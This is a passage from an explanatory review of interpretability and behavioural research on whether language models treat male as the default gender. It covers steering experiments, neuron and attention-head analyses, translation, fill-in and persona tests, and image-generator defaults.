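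eggsyntax took the features that raised the activation of the predicted word by at least 1.0 and picked out those related to gender. These supplied 73.8% of the activation behind *woman* but only 28.8% of the activation behind *man*, leaving aside the part of the computation that the graph could not assign to any feature. In absolute terms, gender features contributed 2.4 times as much to *woman* as to *man*.

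If both comparisons cover the same features, the two words received about the same total support. In that case, features unrelated to gender, such as those for *young* and for people in general, gave *man* nearly three times as much support as they gave *woman*. We would expect this from a male default, where the general idea of a young person already favours *man*, and *woman* needs additional support from female features. However, the simplest marked-female account has no male features at all, and here their share was 28.8%.

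The steering results were also lopsided. Setting the female features to −0.1x changed the model's answer for Mary from *woman* to *man*, but setting the male features to −0.5x or −1.0x never produced a female noun for John.

The post does not define these settings, which could mean two things:

- **Subtraction.** −0.1x removes a tenth of each feature's strength, and −1.0x deletes the feature.
- **Multiplication.** −0.1x deletes the feature and pushes slightly the other way, and −1.0x reverses it completely.

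The result doesn't fit the idea that male and female are opposite poles with no default, whether the intervention is read as subtraction or multiplication. If that idea were right, subtracting a tenth of the female signal should not have been enough to produce *man*, and reversing the male signal through multiplication should have produced *woman*.

The results fit a marked female category, but they also fit male and female as opposite poles with an output that favours *man*. Removing the male features should leave the probability of *man* unchanged if female is the marked category, and lower it if the two are opposite poles. However, eggsyntax reports only which kind of noun was most probable. *Man* is also a more common word than *woman*, so the model could be defaulting to the word rather than the category. eggsyntax guesses that men appear more often in the training text and that treating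 one gender as the default saves computation.

Two prompts are very little evidence, and the result depends on which features eggsyntax grouped together. Any features outside the male group that respond to the name *John* and favour *man* would have kept *man* ahead. Steering can also push a model outside its normal range. When eggsyntax strengthened the male features by 0.5x, the model wrote that John was a young, energetic cat. A prompt with no gender, such as *My neighbour was a young*, would be a useful addition.

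The post also includes a quick, inconclusive check in German, French and Spanish. The German prompt ended in *ein junger*, where the adjective ending calls for a masculine noun. Unsurprisingly, 81% of the probability went to male nouns and none to female ones. For the Spanish prompt, *Esa persona era mi* ("That person was my"), female nouns received 25% and male nouns 16%, but *persona* is grammatically feminine. After commenters pointed out such problems, eggsyntax advised readers to ignore the comparison.

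### Swapping gender directions in GPT-2 Small

In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) swapped the male and female signals in GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model, instead of weakening one of them. They used English sentences such as *So David is a really great friend, isn't*, where the next word should be *he*.

Each layer has several attention heads working in parallel, and each head writes its output through a fixed matrix. Ahmad and colleagues split each head's matrix into directions at right angles to one another, using a standard technique, singular value decomposition. Each direction affects the same words in every sentence, and only its strength depends on the text. The directions in the table raise the model's scores for the words in the first column when their strength is positive and lower them when it is negative.

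| Words that the direction raises | Layer | Average strength, sentences about men | Average strength, sentences about women |
|---|---|---|---|
| *his*, *he* | 9 | 0.115 | −0.453 |
| *his*, *him* | 11 | 0.134 | −0.412 |
| *her*, *she* | 10 | −0.273 | 0.652 |
| *her*, *she* (a second direction) | 10 | −0.241 | 0.512 |
| *their*, *they* | 9 | −0.334 | −0.174 |
| *they*, *them* | 6 | −0.196 | −0.114 |

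In the first four rows, sentences about men fall on one side of zero and sentences about women on the other, but those about men are always closer to it. Zero means more here than in a probe, because a direction with zero strength adds nothing to the output. The directions for *he* therefore have their largest effect in sentences about women, where they make male pronouns less likely. In the Spanish word vectors that Zhou and colleagues plotted, the feminine forms were also further from zero.

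Another direction raises *herself* and *her*, and its strength is nearly the same in sentences about men (0.755) and women (0.774). It therefore works like a constant in favour of feminine words. The model's neutral point depends on all such constants together, so it need not be at zero on the four gender directions.

For the swap, Ahmad and colleagues replaced the strength of each gender direction with its average from sentences about the other gender. They then repeated the swap with its effect multiplied by 2, 5 and larger factors. The table shows how often the model's prediction changed to the other pronoun.

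| Multiplier | *He* changed to *she* | *She* changed to *he* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (natural strength) | 83.5% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 100% | 67.0% |
| 5 or more | 100% | 100% |

At high strengths the swap works equally well in both directions, but at natural strength *he* seems much easier to overturn than *she*. This is the opposite of what eggsyntax found in Gemma.

The average scores suggest that this difference has little to do with gender directions. Before the swap, the correct pronoun led by 2.53 in sentences about men and by 2.84 in sentences about women, on the logarithmic scale. Raising the multiplier from 1 to 2 reduced the two leads by almost the same amount, 2.72 and 2.74. A swap at natural strength should therefore have reduced them to about −0.2 and 0.1. The reported leads are −1.10 and 1.01, each about 0.9 further towards *she* than expected.

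The recalculated scores thus seem to include a fixed bonus for *she* in addition to the effect of the swap, possibly because they leave out an output constant that favours *he*. Without the bonus, the two flip rates at natural strength would probably have been much closer.

Even equal flip rates would not be evidence for opposite poles, because a swap should change the pronoun under all three accounts. With the marked-female coordinates, for example, a swap changes *father* from 0 to −2 and *mother* from −2 to 0, so the model treats each word as the other. A default would be visible only if neither signal were present, which never happens in a swap. Ahmad and colleagues could turn their experiment into a removal test by using average strengths from sentences about people of unknown gender, such as *So the student is a really great friend, isn't*.

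### Neurons that work in both directions

If a model had separate male and female features, we might expect separate neurons for them. In *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) looked for gender neurons in Llama-7B, a 2023 model. A neuron computes one number from the text, called its coefficient, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the model's state. A positive coefficient makes one set of words more likely and another less likely, and a negative coefficient does the reverse.

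Yu and Ananiadou compared the prompts *The guard is a* and *The nurse is a*. *Man* ranked well above *woman* after the first prompt and below it after the second. Their paper gives the coefficients of four neurons that were important for both predictions.

| Neuron | Words that a positive coefficient raises | *The guard is a* | *The nurse is a* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 11 | *herself*, *woman* | −0.04 | 0.15 |
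| Layer 14 | *himself*, *male* | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| Layer 18 (attention) | *himself*, *gentleman* | 0.38 | −0.41 |
| Layer 20 | *herself*, *mother* | −0.03 | 1.09 |

All four neurons change sign between the sentences, and each raises the words of one gender while lowering those of the other. This looks like evidence that the model represents male and female as opposite poles.

The coefficients are less uniform in size. The layer 18 neuron is almost symmetric. The layer 20 neuron is nearly inactive for *guard* and strongly active for *nurse*, as a female feature would be. The layer 14 neuron responds more to *guard*. Testing a neutral sentence such as *The person is a* would show which of these coefficients differ from the neutral value.

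A neuron that makes *herself* more likely and *himself* less likely is also compatible with female being the marked category. The model's output has to favor one word over the other, so evidence that someone is female should lower the probability of *himself*. The neuron can have both effects even if the model represents male only as the absence of female.

Yu and Ananiadou also found "general neurons" in the early layers that respond to the marker at the start of every text. The model processes this marker before any words, so the neurons' response to it cannot depend on what follows. They may therefore be a transformer counterpart to the constants that favoured *he* in the 2019 LSTM. Yu and Ananiadou suggest that these neurons make common words more likely, which would help *man* more than *woman*.

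Switching them off is not a practical way to test for a default, because other tasks also depend on them. Disabling just two reduced accuracy from 63.5% to 31.5% in reading comprehension and from 51.9% to 7.5% in arithmetic.

Llama-7B favours male wording in ordinary sentences. Yu and Ananiadou compared pairs like *The nurse is a man* and *The nurse is a woman* for 100 professions, and the male version was more predictable in 80.3% of cases. The figure was between 87% and 94% for hobbies, colours, actions and personality traits. The frequency of male words could explain this even if the model doesn't represent men and women asymmetrically.

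### Shared circuits for facts and stereotypes

Language models seem to use many of the same mechanisms to predict that a sister is female, which is true by definition, and that a nurse is female, which is only a guess. Veloso and Schütze searched for the circuits behind each kind of prediction in Llama-3.1-8B and Olmo-7B and published their results in May 2026.

They paired each sentence with a copy in which the subject had the other gender, then estimated how much each connection in the model contributed to the difference in output. For each task, they kept the smallest circuit they could find that recovered at least 80% of the model's performance. Like centring word pairs, this method only compares male with female, so it cannot show what the model does for a person without a stated gender.

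The circuits overlapped heavily. Llama's circuit for stating the gender of someone like a nurse also performed at least as well as the whole model on a factual task, stating the gender of someone the text calls *he* or *she*. In 2024, Dunefsky and Cohan had similarly found that a model used the same features to predict a pronoun from a name as to predict an occupation from one.

In related work, Trinley and colleagues found evidence that stereotypes and pronouns given in the text depend on the same few attention heads, which retrieve an occupation and its pronoun as a unit. Disabling 11 of these heads in OLMo-2-7B reduced accuracy on 50 test sentences from 80% to 16%, while disabling 11 random heads had no effect.

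Because of this overlap, removing stereotypes also damages factual knowledge. Veloso and Schütze zeroed out the neurons that contributed most to stereotypical answers. The table gives Llama's probabilities for the expected gender, the other gender, and a neutral word (*they* or *person*).

| Sentences | Neurons set to zero | Expected gender | Other gender | Neutral word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | None | 91.5% | 7.2% | 1.3% |
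| Factual | 50 | 79.9% | 12.4% | 7.8% |
| Stereotypical | None | 67.7% | 28.9% | 3.4% |
| Stereotypical | 50 | 47.0% | 23.8% | 29.2% |

Setting 50 random neurons to zero changed almost nothing. For the stereotypical sentences, the lost probability went to neutral words, and the other gender also became less likely. If male were the only fallback, sentences about nurses should have shifted from female to male.

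But this result depends heavily on the value the neurons are set to. When Veloso and Schütze set the same number of neurons to their average activity instead of zero, neutral words rose only to 7.3% and the other gender rose slightly, to 31.2%. Zero may be an unusual value for these neurons, just as it may be the wrong neutral point for a deleted direction. In Olmo, setting 50 neurons to their averages still reduced the expected answer in factual sentences from 90.1% to 57.5%, so the damage to factual knowledge does not depend on using zero.

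The removal test would require the results of these deletions to be split by gender. Veloso and Schütze do not split them, but they do report separate probabilities for each gender in the intact models.

| Model | Evidence of gender | *She* after feminine evidence | *He* after masculine evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | First name | 79% | 77% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Gendered noun (*sister*) | 55% | 66% |
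| Llama-3.1-8B | Stereotype (*nurse*) | 15% | 55% |
| Olmo-7B | First name | 80% | 74% |
| Olmo-7B | Gendered noun (*sister*) | 58% | 68% |
| Olmo-7B | Stereotype (*nurse*) | 9% | 36% |

Given a first name, both models predict *she* at least as confidently as *he*. Given only a stereotype, they are about four times as likely to predict the expected pronoun when the stereotype is masculine as when it is feminine. The 2019 LSTM showed the same pattern with job titles.

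The asymmetry is much smaller when the prompt asks for the person's gender and the answer is a word like *female* or *male*. In Llama, the expected answer then has a probability of 8% for feminine stereotypes and 12% for masculine ones. In Olmo, the probabilities are 12% and 13%. If male were the default in the representation of the person, we would expect a similar gap for pronouns and gender words. Much of the default may therefore arise in the choice between *he* and *she*. Alternatively, a direct question about gender may make the models rely more on the stereotype.

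### *They* as a third category

The three accounts are easier to tell apart when a model has more than two pronouns to choose from. Trinley and colleagues included *they* in their June 2026 study of pronoun fidelity, a model's ability to keep using the pronoun that a text has given someone. Their simplest fill-in texts mention only one person, such as a technician whom the first sentence calls *they*. The model chooses among *he*, *she* and *they*, so random guessing would give about 33% accuracy.

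| Model | *He* | *She* | *They* |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-1B | 78.4% | 72.5% | 15.1% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 98.2% | 79.6% | 30.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.4% | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 96.4% | 97.6% | 85.5% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 95.8% | 90.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 88.6% | 61.1% | 100.0% |

The pronoun forms include *him*, *her* and the other cases of each pronoun. Two of the smaller models seldom used *they* even when the text had just used it, while Llama-3.1-8B always did. When a sentence about another person with a different pronoun came in between, Llama's accuracy fell to 33% for *he* and 24% for *she* but stayed at 97% for *they*. Llama's high score for *they* therefore seems to come partly from a general preference for that pronoun.

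The researchers also recorded which pronoun each model preferred for 60 occupations when the text gave none. OLMo-2-1B preferred *he* for all of them, including *nurse*. OLMo-2-7B preferred *she* for all but five, including *plumber* and *mechanic*. Llama-3.1-70B preferred *they* for most occupations and *she* for about a dozen, including *nurse* and *librarian*, but *he* for none. In that model, *they* seems to be the unmarked pronoun and *she* the marked one.

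These preferences may depend on the exact test. OLMo-2-7B preferred *she* for almost every occupation, but when a pronoun had already been stated, it kept *he* more reliably than *she*. All ten models had received further training to follow instructions, and the prompt listed the three pronouns as options, so their defaults may differ from those of a model that simply continues a text.

A model that prefers *they* could still represent gender on a single scale, with *he* at one end and *she* at the other, and choose *they* whenever a person falls near the middle. The position of *they* inside the model would be better evidence, but Trinley and colleagues did not design their analysis to measure it. Their summary of each model's behaviour gives the three pronouns separate weights, so it does not test whether one lies between the other two. Dunefsky and Cohan's method instead starts from the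 difference between the scores for *she* and *he*, which puts gender on a single scale and leaves *they* out.

GPT-2 Small has separate directions for *they*, which it would not need if *they* were only the midpoint between *he* and *she*. But most uses of *they* in GPT-2's training text were probably plural, so these directions may represent number rather than a third gender. Singular value decomposition also makes the directions within a head perpendicular, whatever they represent. A more direct test would compare a model's vectors for the technician in three versions of the same sentence, with *he*, *she* and *they*. The vector from the *they* version could lie halfway between the other two, close to the *he* vector, or off the line between them.

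Newer pronouns such as *xe* would avoid the confusion with plural *they*, but Trinley and colleagues left them out. These pronouns are rare in training text, and models usually split them into several tokens, which makes them hard to compare with *he* and *she*. An earlier study of model behaviour, which introduced the test sentences, included *xe*. In that study, accuracy was highest for *he*, followed by *she*, *they* and *xe*.

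## What models assume when gender is left unstated

Trinley and colleagues found that the default pronoun differs from model to model. Tests like theirs need only a model's output, so researchers can also use them on commercial systems whose vectors are not public. The tests show what a model writes about a person of unknown gender, but several different internal workings could produce the same text.

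### One pronoun in a translation

The English word *librarian* can refer to anyone, but an Italian translation has to use either the feminine *la bibliotecaria* or the masculine *il bibliotecario*. In "The analyst consulted with the librarian because she knows a lot about books", the pronoun shows that the feminine is right. For *Are We Paying Attention to Her?* (2025), Manna, Alishahi and colleagues gave three translation systems 1,584 sentences of this kind, each in one version with *he* and one with *she*. Half of the sentences were about jobs held mostly by men in the United States, and the other half were about jobs held mostly by women.

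Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, repeated the test with three language models, each with 7 billion parameters. The first, Llama 2, is a general model from 2023. TowerBase is Llama 2 trained further on data that included translations, and TowerInstruct is TowerBase trained further to follow instructions.

The table shows how often each system gave the job noun the gender of the pronoun. The last column gives the share of sentences each system got right in both versions.

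| System | Men's job, *he* | Men's job, *she* | Women's job, *he* | Women's job, *she* | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPUS-MT | 77.3% | 9.2% | 59.1% | 34.1% | 6.1% |
| NLLB-200 | 87.4% | 24.2% | 70.4% | 62.5% | 30.2% |
| mBART | 92.2% | 35.9% | 71.9% | 61.0% | 38.5% |
| Llama 2 | 90.2% | 9.9% | 70.2% | 39.5% | 13.1% |
| TowerBase | 88.5% | 8.4% | 64.7% | 41.9% | 12.3% |
| TowerInstruct | 86.5% | 40.9% | 58.4% | 65.4% | 36.7% |

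When the pronoun went against the job's stereotype, the systems failed to match its gender far more often for *she* than for *he*. The three systems from 2025 failed to produce a feminine form for *she* with men's jobs in 64–91% of cases, and a masculine form for *he* with women's jobs in 28–41%. None of the three wrote *la meccanica* for a female mechanic.

A system that always wrote the masculine would score 100% on sentences with *he*, so a high score there doesn't show that the system used the pronoun. The pronoun's effect is the increase in feminine forms when *he* changes to *she*. In mBART, this increase was at least 28 percentage points for stereotypically male jobs and at least 33 for stereotypically female jobs. (These are minimums because an automatic tool found no gender in some translations, and those counted as errors.) The pronoun may therefore have had about the same effect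 on both kinds of job, although stereotypically male jobs were much more likely to be translated as masculine to begin with. In NLLB-200, the increase was at most 24 points for stereotypically male jobs and at least 33 for stereotypically female jobs, so *she* did have less effect on stereotypically male nouns.

The 2026 study also replaced the pronouns with *they*, which removes the evidence of gender. Among translations with a detectable gender, 85.3% were masculine in Llama 2, 85.6% in TowerBase and 75.2% in TowerInstruct. Manna and colleagues call this share the "Prior Bias" and treat it as a direct measure of the default. But Italian conventionally uses the masculine for a person of unknown gender, so a system could produce it without representing the person as male. The test cannot distinguish this generic use from a masculine that means the person is male.

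### Hidden words in novels

This problem does not arise when a model fills in English words, since English has the neutral word *person*. *Crossing the Gender Binary*, published in October 2026, hid the words *man*, *woman* and *person* and their plurals in sentences from 700 general novels and 336 works of science fiction. It used RoBERTa, a 2019 model similar to BERT, to predict the missing words. The researchers first removed cases in which *man* meant humanity, then sorted the model's predictions by gender. The table gives the rates for general fiction, with science fiction in brackets. The remaining predictions named no gender or were unclear.

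| Hidden word | Masculine prediction | Feminine prediction | Neutral prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| *man* | 41.7% (39.8%) | 8.2% (9.5%) | 27.7% (30.1%) |
| *woman* | 16.8% (17.2%) | 34.3% (34.4%) | 24.2% (26.9%) |
| *person* | 14.9% (11.4%) | 7.5% (5.1%) | 52.4% (57.4%) |

RoBERTa replaced *woman* with a masculine word in about one case in six, and *man* with a feminine word in fewer than one in ten. The researchers infer that its training texts present the male as the usual subject of human action and define the female in relation to it, in the way de Beauvoir described. Some of their examples fit this well, such as a sentence by Ursula Le Guin about women who "ran the cities and towns", for which the model's top prediction was *men*, with a probability of 0.747.

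A simpler explanation also fits the rates, and it doesn't require the model to store *woman* as *man* plus something extra. Suppose that the rest of a sentence favours the hidden word's own gender by 3.2 to 1, whether that word is *man* or *woman*, and that masculine words have a fixed advantage of 1.6 to 1 everywhere. The ratio of own-gender to other-gender predictions is then about 5 to 1 for *man* (3.2 × 1.6) and 2 to 1 for *woman* (3.2 ÷ 1.6), which matches the results for general fiction. The advantage could come from the higher frequency of masculine words or from a default in the representation or the readout.

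The neutral predictions are harder to reconcile with a marked female category. If *man* and *person* were alike in gender, models should replace *man* with *person* much more often than they replace *woman* with *person*. The researchers expected this, but the difference was only about three percentage points. Relative to how often models kept each word's gender, they replaced *woman* slightly more often.

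They argue that the two words still become neutral in different ways. *Man* tends to become *person* in phrases that count or rank people, such as "the last person in the world", while *woman* tends to become *person* in phrases that sort people into types, such as "the sort of person who". The evidence for this asymmetry is twelve examples they chose as illustrations.

### From "a person" to "a man"

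In 2021, Dawkins tested for the same asymmetry in models' inferences. If a model treats *woman* as *person* plus an extra property and *man* as just *person*, it should accept the step from "a person" to "a man", because that adds no information, and reject the step to "a woman". Dawkins named this pattern, which would be the behavioural form of a privative contrast, "marked attribute bias".

The model's answers leaned in the predicted direction, but the gap was large only for the pronouns *he* and *she*. With nouns such as *man* and *woman*, the model usually rejected both steps.

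Dawkins also replaced the gendered words with 32 stereotyped job titles. The model gave a probability of 0.34 that the person had a stereotypically male job, such as doctor or engineer, and 0.17 that the person had a stereotypically female one, such as nurse or maid. Dividing the jobs into two random groups almost never produced such a large difference. Being a person doesn't imply having either kind of job, so the model may have placed *person* closer to stereotypically male words. The model would also produce this difference if it represented male and female as opposite poles, with *person* slightly on the male side.

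The geometry of the vectors predicted this behaviour poorly. Across 16 sets of word vectors, the standard measure of bias, words' average projection on a single gender direction, correlated at only 0.10 with the size of the errors. The best of the five existing measures reached 0.43, and with 16 cases even that could be due to chance. A new measure based on four directions between male and female first names reached 0.67, although Dawkins chose the number of directions because it gave a good result. These vectors and the small inference model are now of historical interest, but the weak correlations are a reason not to predict outputs from one gender direction, or the reverse.

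### Chat models that write more women than men

The results described so far all lean male, but recent chat models often lean female when a user asks for a character. In *More of the Same*, Mickel, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2025) asked 2024 versions of GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B for personas and biographies of people in 63 occupations. They generated 100 texts for each occupation and prompt without mentioning gender, then identified each character's gender mainly by counting pronouns.

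GPT-3.5, GPT-4o-mini and Llama all wrote about women more often than men on average, and more often than US labour statistics would predict. The results are counts of occupations in each tenth of the scale, not one percentage per model. For occupations with mostly male workers, GPT-3.5 often wrote few women, while GPT-4o-mini more often wrote a majority of women. Occupations with mostly female workers also became more female, many of them reaching 70% to 100%. The exceptions were manual jobs such as plumber, carpenter and technician, where the share of women hardly changed. GPT-3.5 and Llama wrote no non-binary characters.

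*Neutrality Bites* (2026), a study of AI-written animal stories, cites a similar earlier finding by Spillner that ChatGPT's stories included too many women in fields dominated by women and also in some dominated by men. By contrast, *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) found that the personas four models wrote for 41 occupations exaggerated the existing imbalance between men and women. The two patterns can coexist. A general lean towards women would raise the female share in every job, while exaggerated stereotypes would still keep carpenters male and secretaries female.

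In studies of Llama 3.1, the default varied with the task. The 70-billion-parameter version mostly preferred *they* in Trinley and colleagues' fill-in test but wrote mostly about women in Mickel and colleagues' biographies. The 8-billion-parameter version leaned towards *he* in Veloso and Schütze's sentences about stereotyped jobs. Model size and later training may explain part of the difference, but so may the task itself. A biography usually needs a name, and a first name largely settles the character's gender before any pronoun appears. A model could therefore tend to choose female names for characters without treating people in general as female.

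*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that models shift from *he* towards *they* when the prompt contains instructions and a reference to gender, which suggest a test of bias. A model's answers in such a test may therefore look more neutral than its ordinary writing.

### Did later training reverse the default?

Mickel and colleagues suspect that developers deliberately increased the number of women in their models' output. Companies rarely publish the intermediate versions that would be needed to check this. The Allen Institute for AI does publish them for OLMo 3, and Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, compared four versions of the model with 7 billion parameters:

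- the base model, which has only learned to continue text;
- the model after training on example instructions and responses;
- the model after further training on pairs of better and worse answers;
- the final model, after reinforcement learning on tasks with answers that a program can check.

Each version of the model wrote 2,400 stories about people in 15 occupations, and another model identified the main character's gender. The odds that the main character was a woman were 2.31 times the base model's after the first stage of later training, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had written about women half the time, women would have been the main characters in 70%, 73% and 76% of stories after the three stages.

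Later training raised the share of women, but the differences between occupations remained much larger and still followed stereotypes. Compared with an artist, a secretary had about eight times the odds of being a woman, and a carpenter had less than a hundredth.

The base model already leaned female before later training. In nearly all of the 84 occupations checked, it wrote a higher share of women than US labour statistics report. The text used in the first stage of later training does not explain the increase, because female words were only 7.7% more common than male words in it and most mentions of the 15 jobs referred to men.

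Gadhia and colleagues also did not give every version the same kind of prompt. A base model does not follow instructions, so they gave it the opening of a first-person description to continue and asked the other versions for a story. The largest increase, between the base model and the next version, coincides with this change of prompt, which may explain some of it. The later increases don't have this problem, but they are small compared with the uncertainty of the estimates. The true ratio could be anywhere from 1.72 to 3.11 after the first stage and from 2.14 to 4.62 after the last.

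The masculine default weakened in the Tower models but did not reverse. Manna and colleagues measured the attention from translated job nouns to the English pronoun *she* in these models. In the attention head where the effect was clearest, the weight rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct. Most of this rise came with the extra translation training, but the share of masculine translations fell only after instruction training. Attention weights are only indirect evidence of how a model responds to *she*, because a head can attend to a word without affecting the translation.

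None of these studies measured how the model's vectors represent a person of unknown gender, so it is unclear whether later training changed that representation or only the choice of words. Researchers could test this directly in OLMo 3 by comparing the vectors for *teacher* in sentences with *he*, with *she* and without a gendered word, in all four versions. If the vector from the neutral sentence stayed in the same place relative to the other two while the share of female characters in the stories rose, later training would have changed mainly the choice of words.

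### Pictures of "a person"

Image generators must give a person an appearance even when the prompt doesn't specify one. The 2022 finding that CLIP more readily applies the label "person" to male faces suggested a male default in models that connect images with text. In January 2026, *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* tested two newer commercial systems, which generate images instead of matching them with labels. Each system produced 400 photorealistic images for each of four prompts, and face-analysis software classified the people in them as men or women. The table gives the share classified as men.

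| Prompt | GPT Image 1.5 | Gemini Flash 2.5 Image |
|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2% | 13.5% |
| "a person" | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| "an individual" | 92.0% | 10.2% |
| "someone" | 27.5% | 0.5% |
| All prompts | 70.6% | 6.3% |

The two systems have opposite defaults overall, so a male default is not an inevitable result of learning from human images and text. The gender GPT Image depicts most often even changes between "a person" and "someone", which mean nearly the same thing. A default can therefore depend on the exact wording, so a single prompt is a poor test of how a system represents people in general.

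### Why outputs cannot decide between the accounts

A model that assumes a CEO is a man might respond oddly to the phrase *male CEO* because it states the default, and a test could mistake this for a bias against men. Something similar may happen with race. In *The Impact of Unstated Norms in Bias Analysis of Language Models*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2024) found that language models wrongly classified sentences mentioning white people as negative more often than the same sentences about most other groups. They suggest that the cause was unfamiliarity rather than hostility, because American writers seldom state that someone is white. Their study did not test gender.

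Even when an output has no such distortion, it combines a model's representation with everything that happens afterwards. Suppose that a model gives *he* 73% of the combined probability of *he* and *she* for a technician of unknown gender, 88% if the text has already used *he* for the technician, and 27% if it has used *she*. On the logarithmic scale, these are scores of 1, 2 and −1. All three accounts can produce them:

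| Account | Constant | Change after *he* | Change after *she* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite poles | +1 | +1, towards the male end | −2, towards the female end |
| Marked female | +1 | +1, from copying the word *he* | −1 from the female feature, −1 from copying *she* |
| Two features | +1 | +1, from the male feature | −2, from the female feature |

It is realistic to add copying to the marked-female account, since Trinley and colleagues found that the most recent pronoun influences a model's choice even when that pronoun refers to someone else. A model that mostly writes *she* is no easier to interpret, because changing the constant from +1 to −1 would make *she* the default in every row without changing how the model represents a stated gender.

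Telling the accounts apart requires measuring or changing something inside the model, as the neutral-word and removal tests do. Deleting the male signal would have to leave copying intact. Otherwise, the share of *he* after *he* would fall from 88% to 73% even if female were the marked category.
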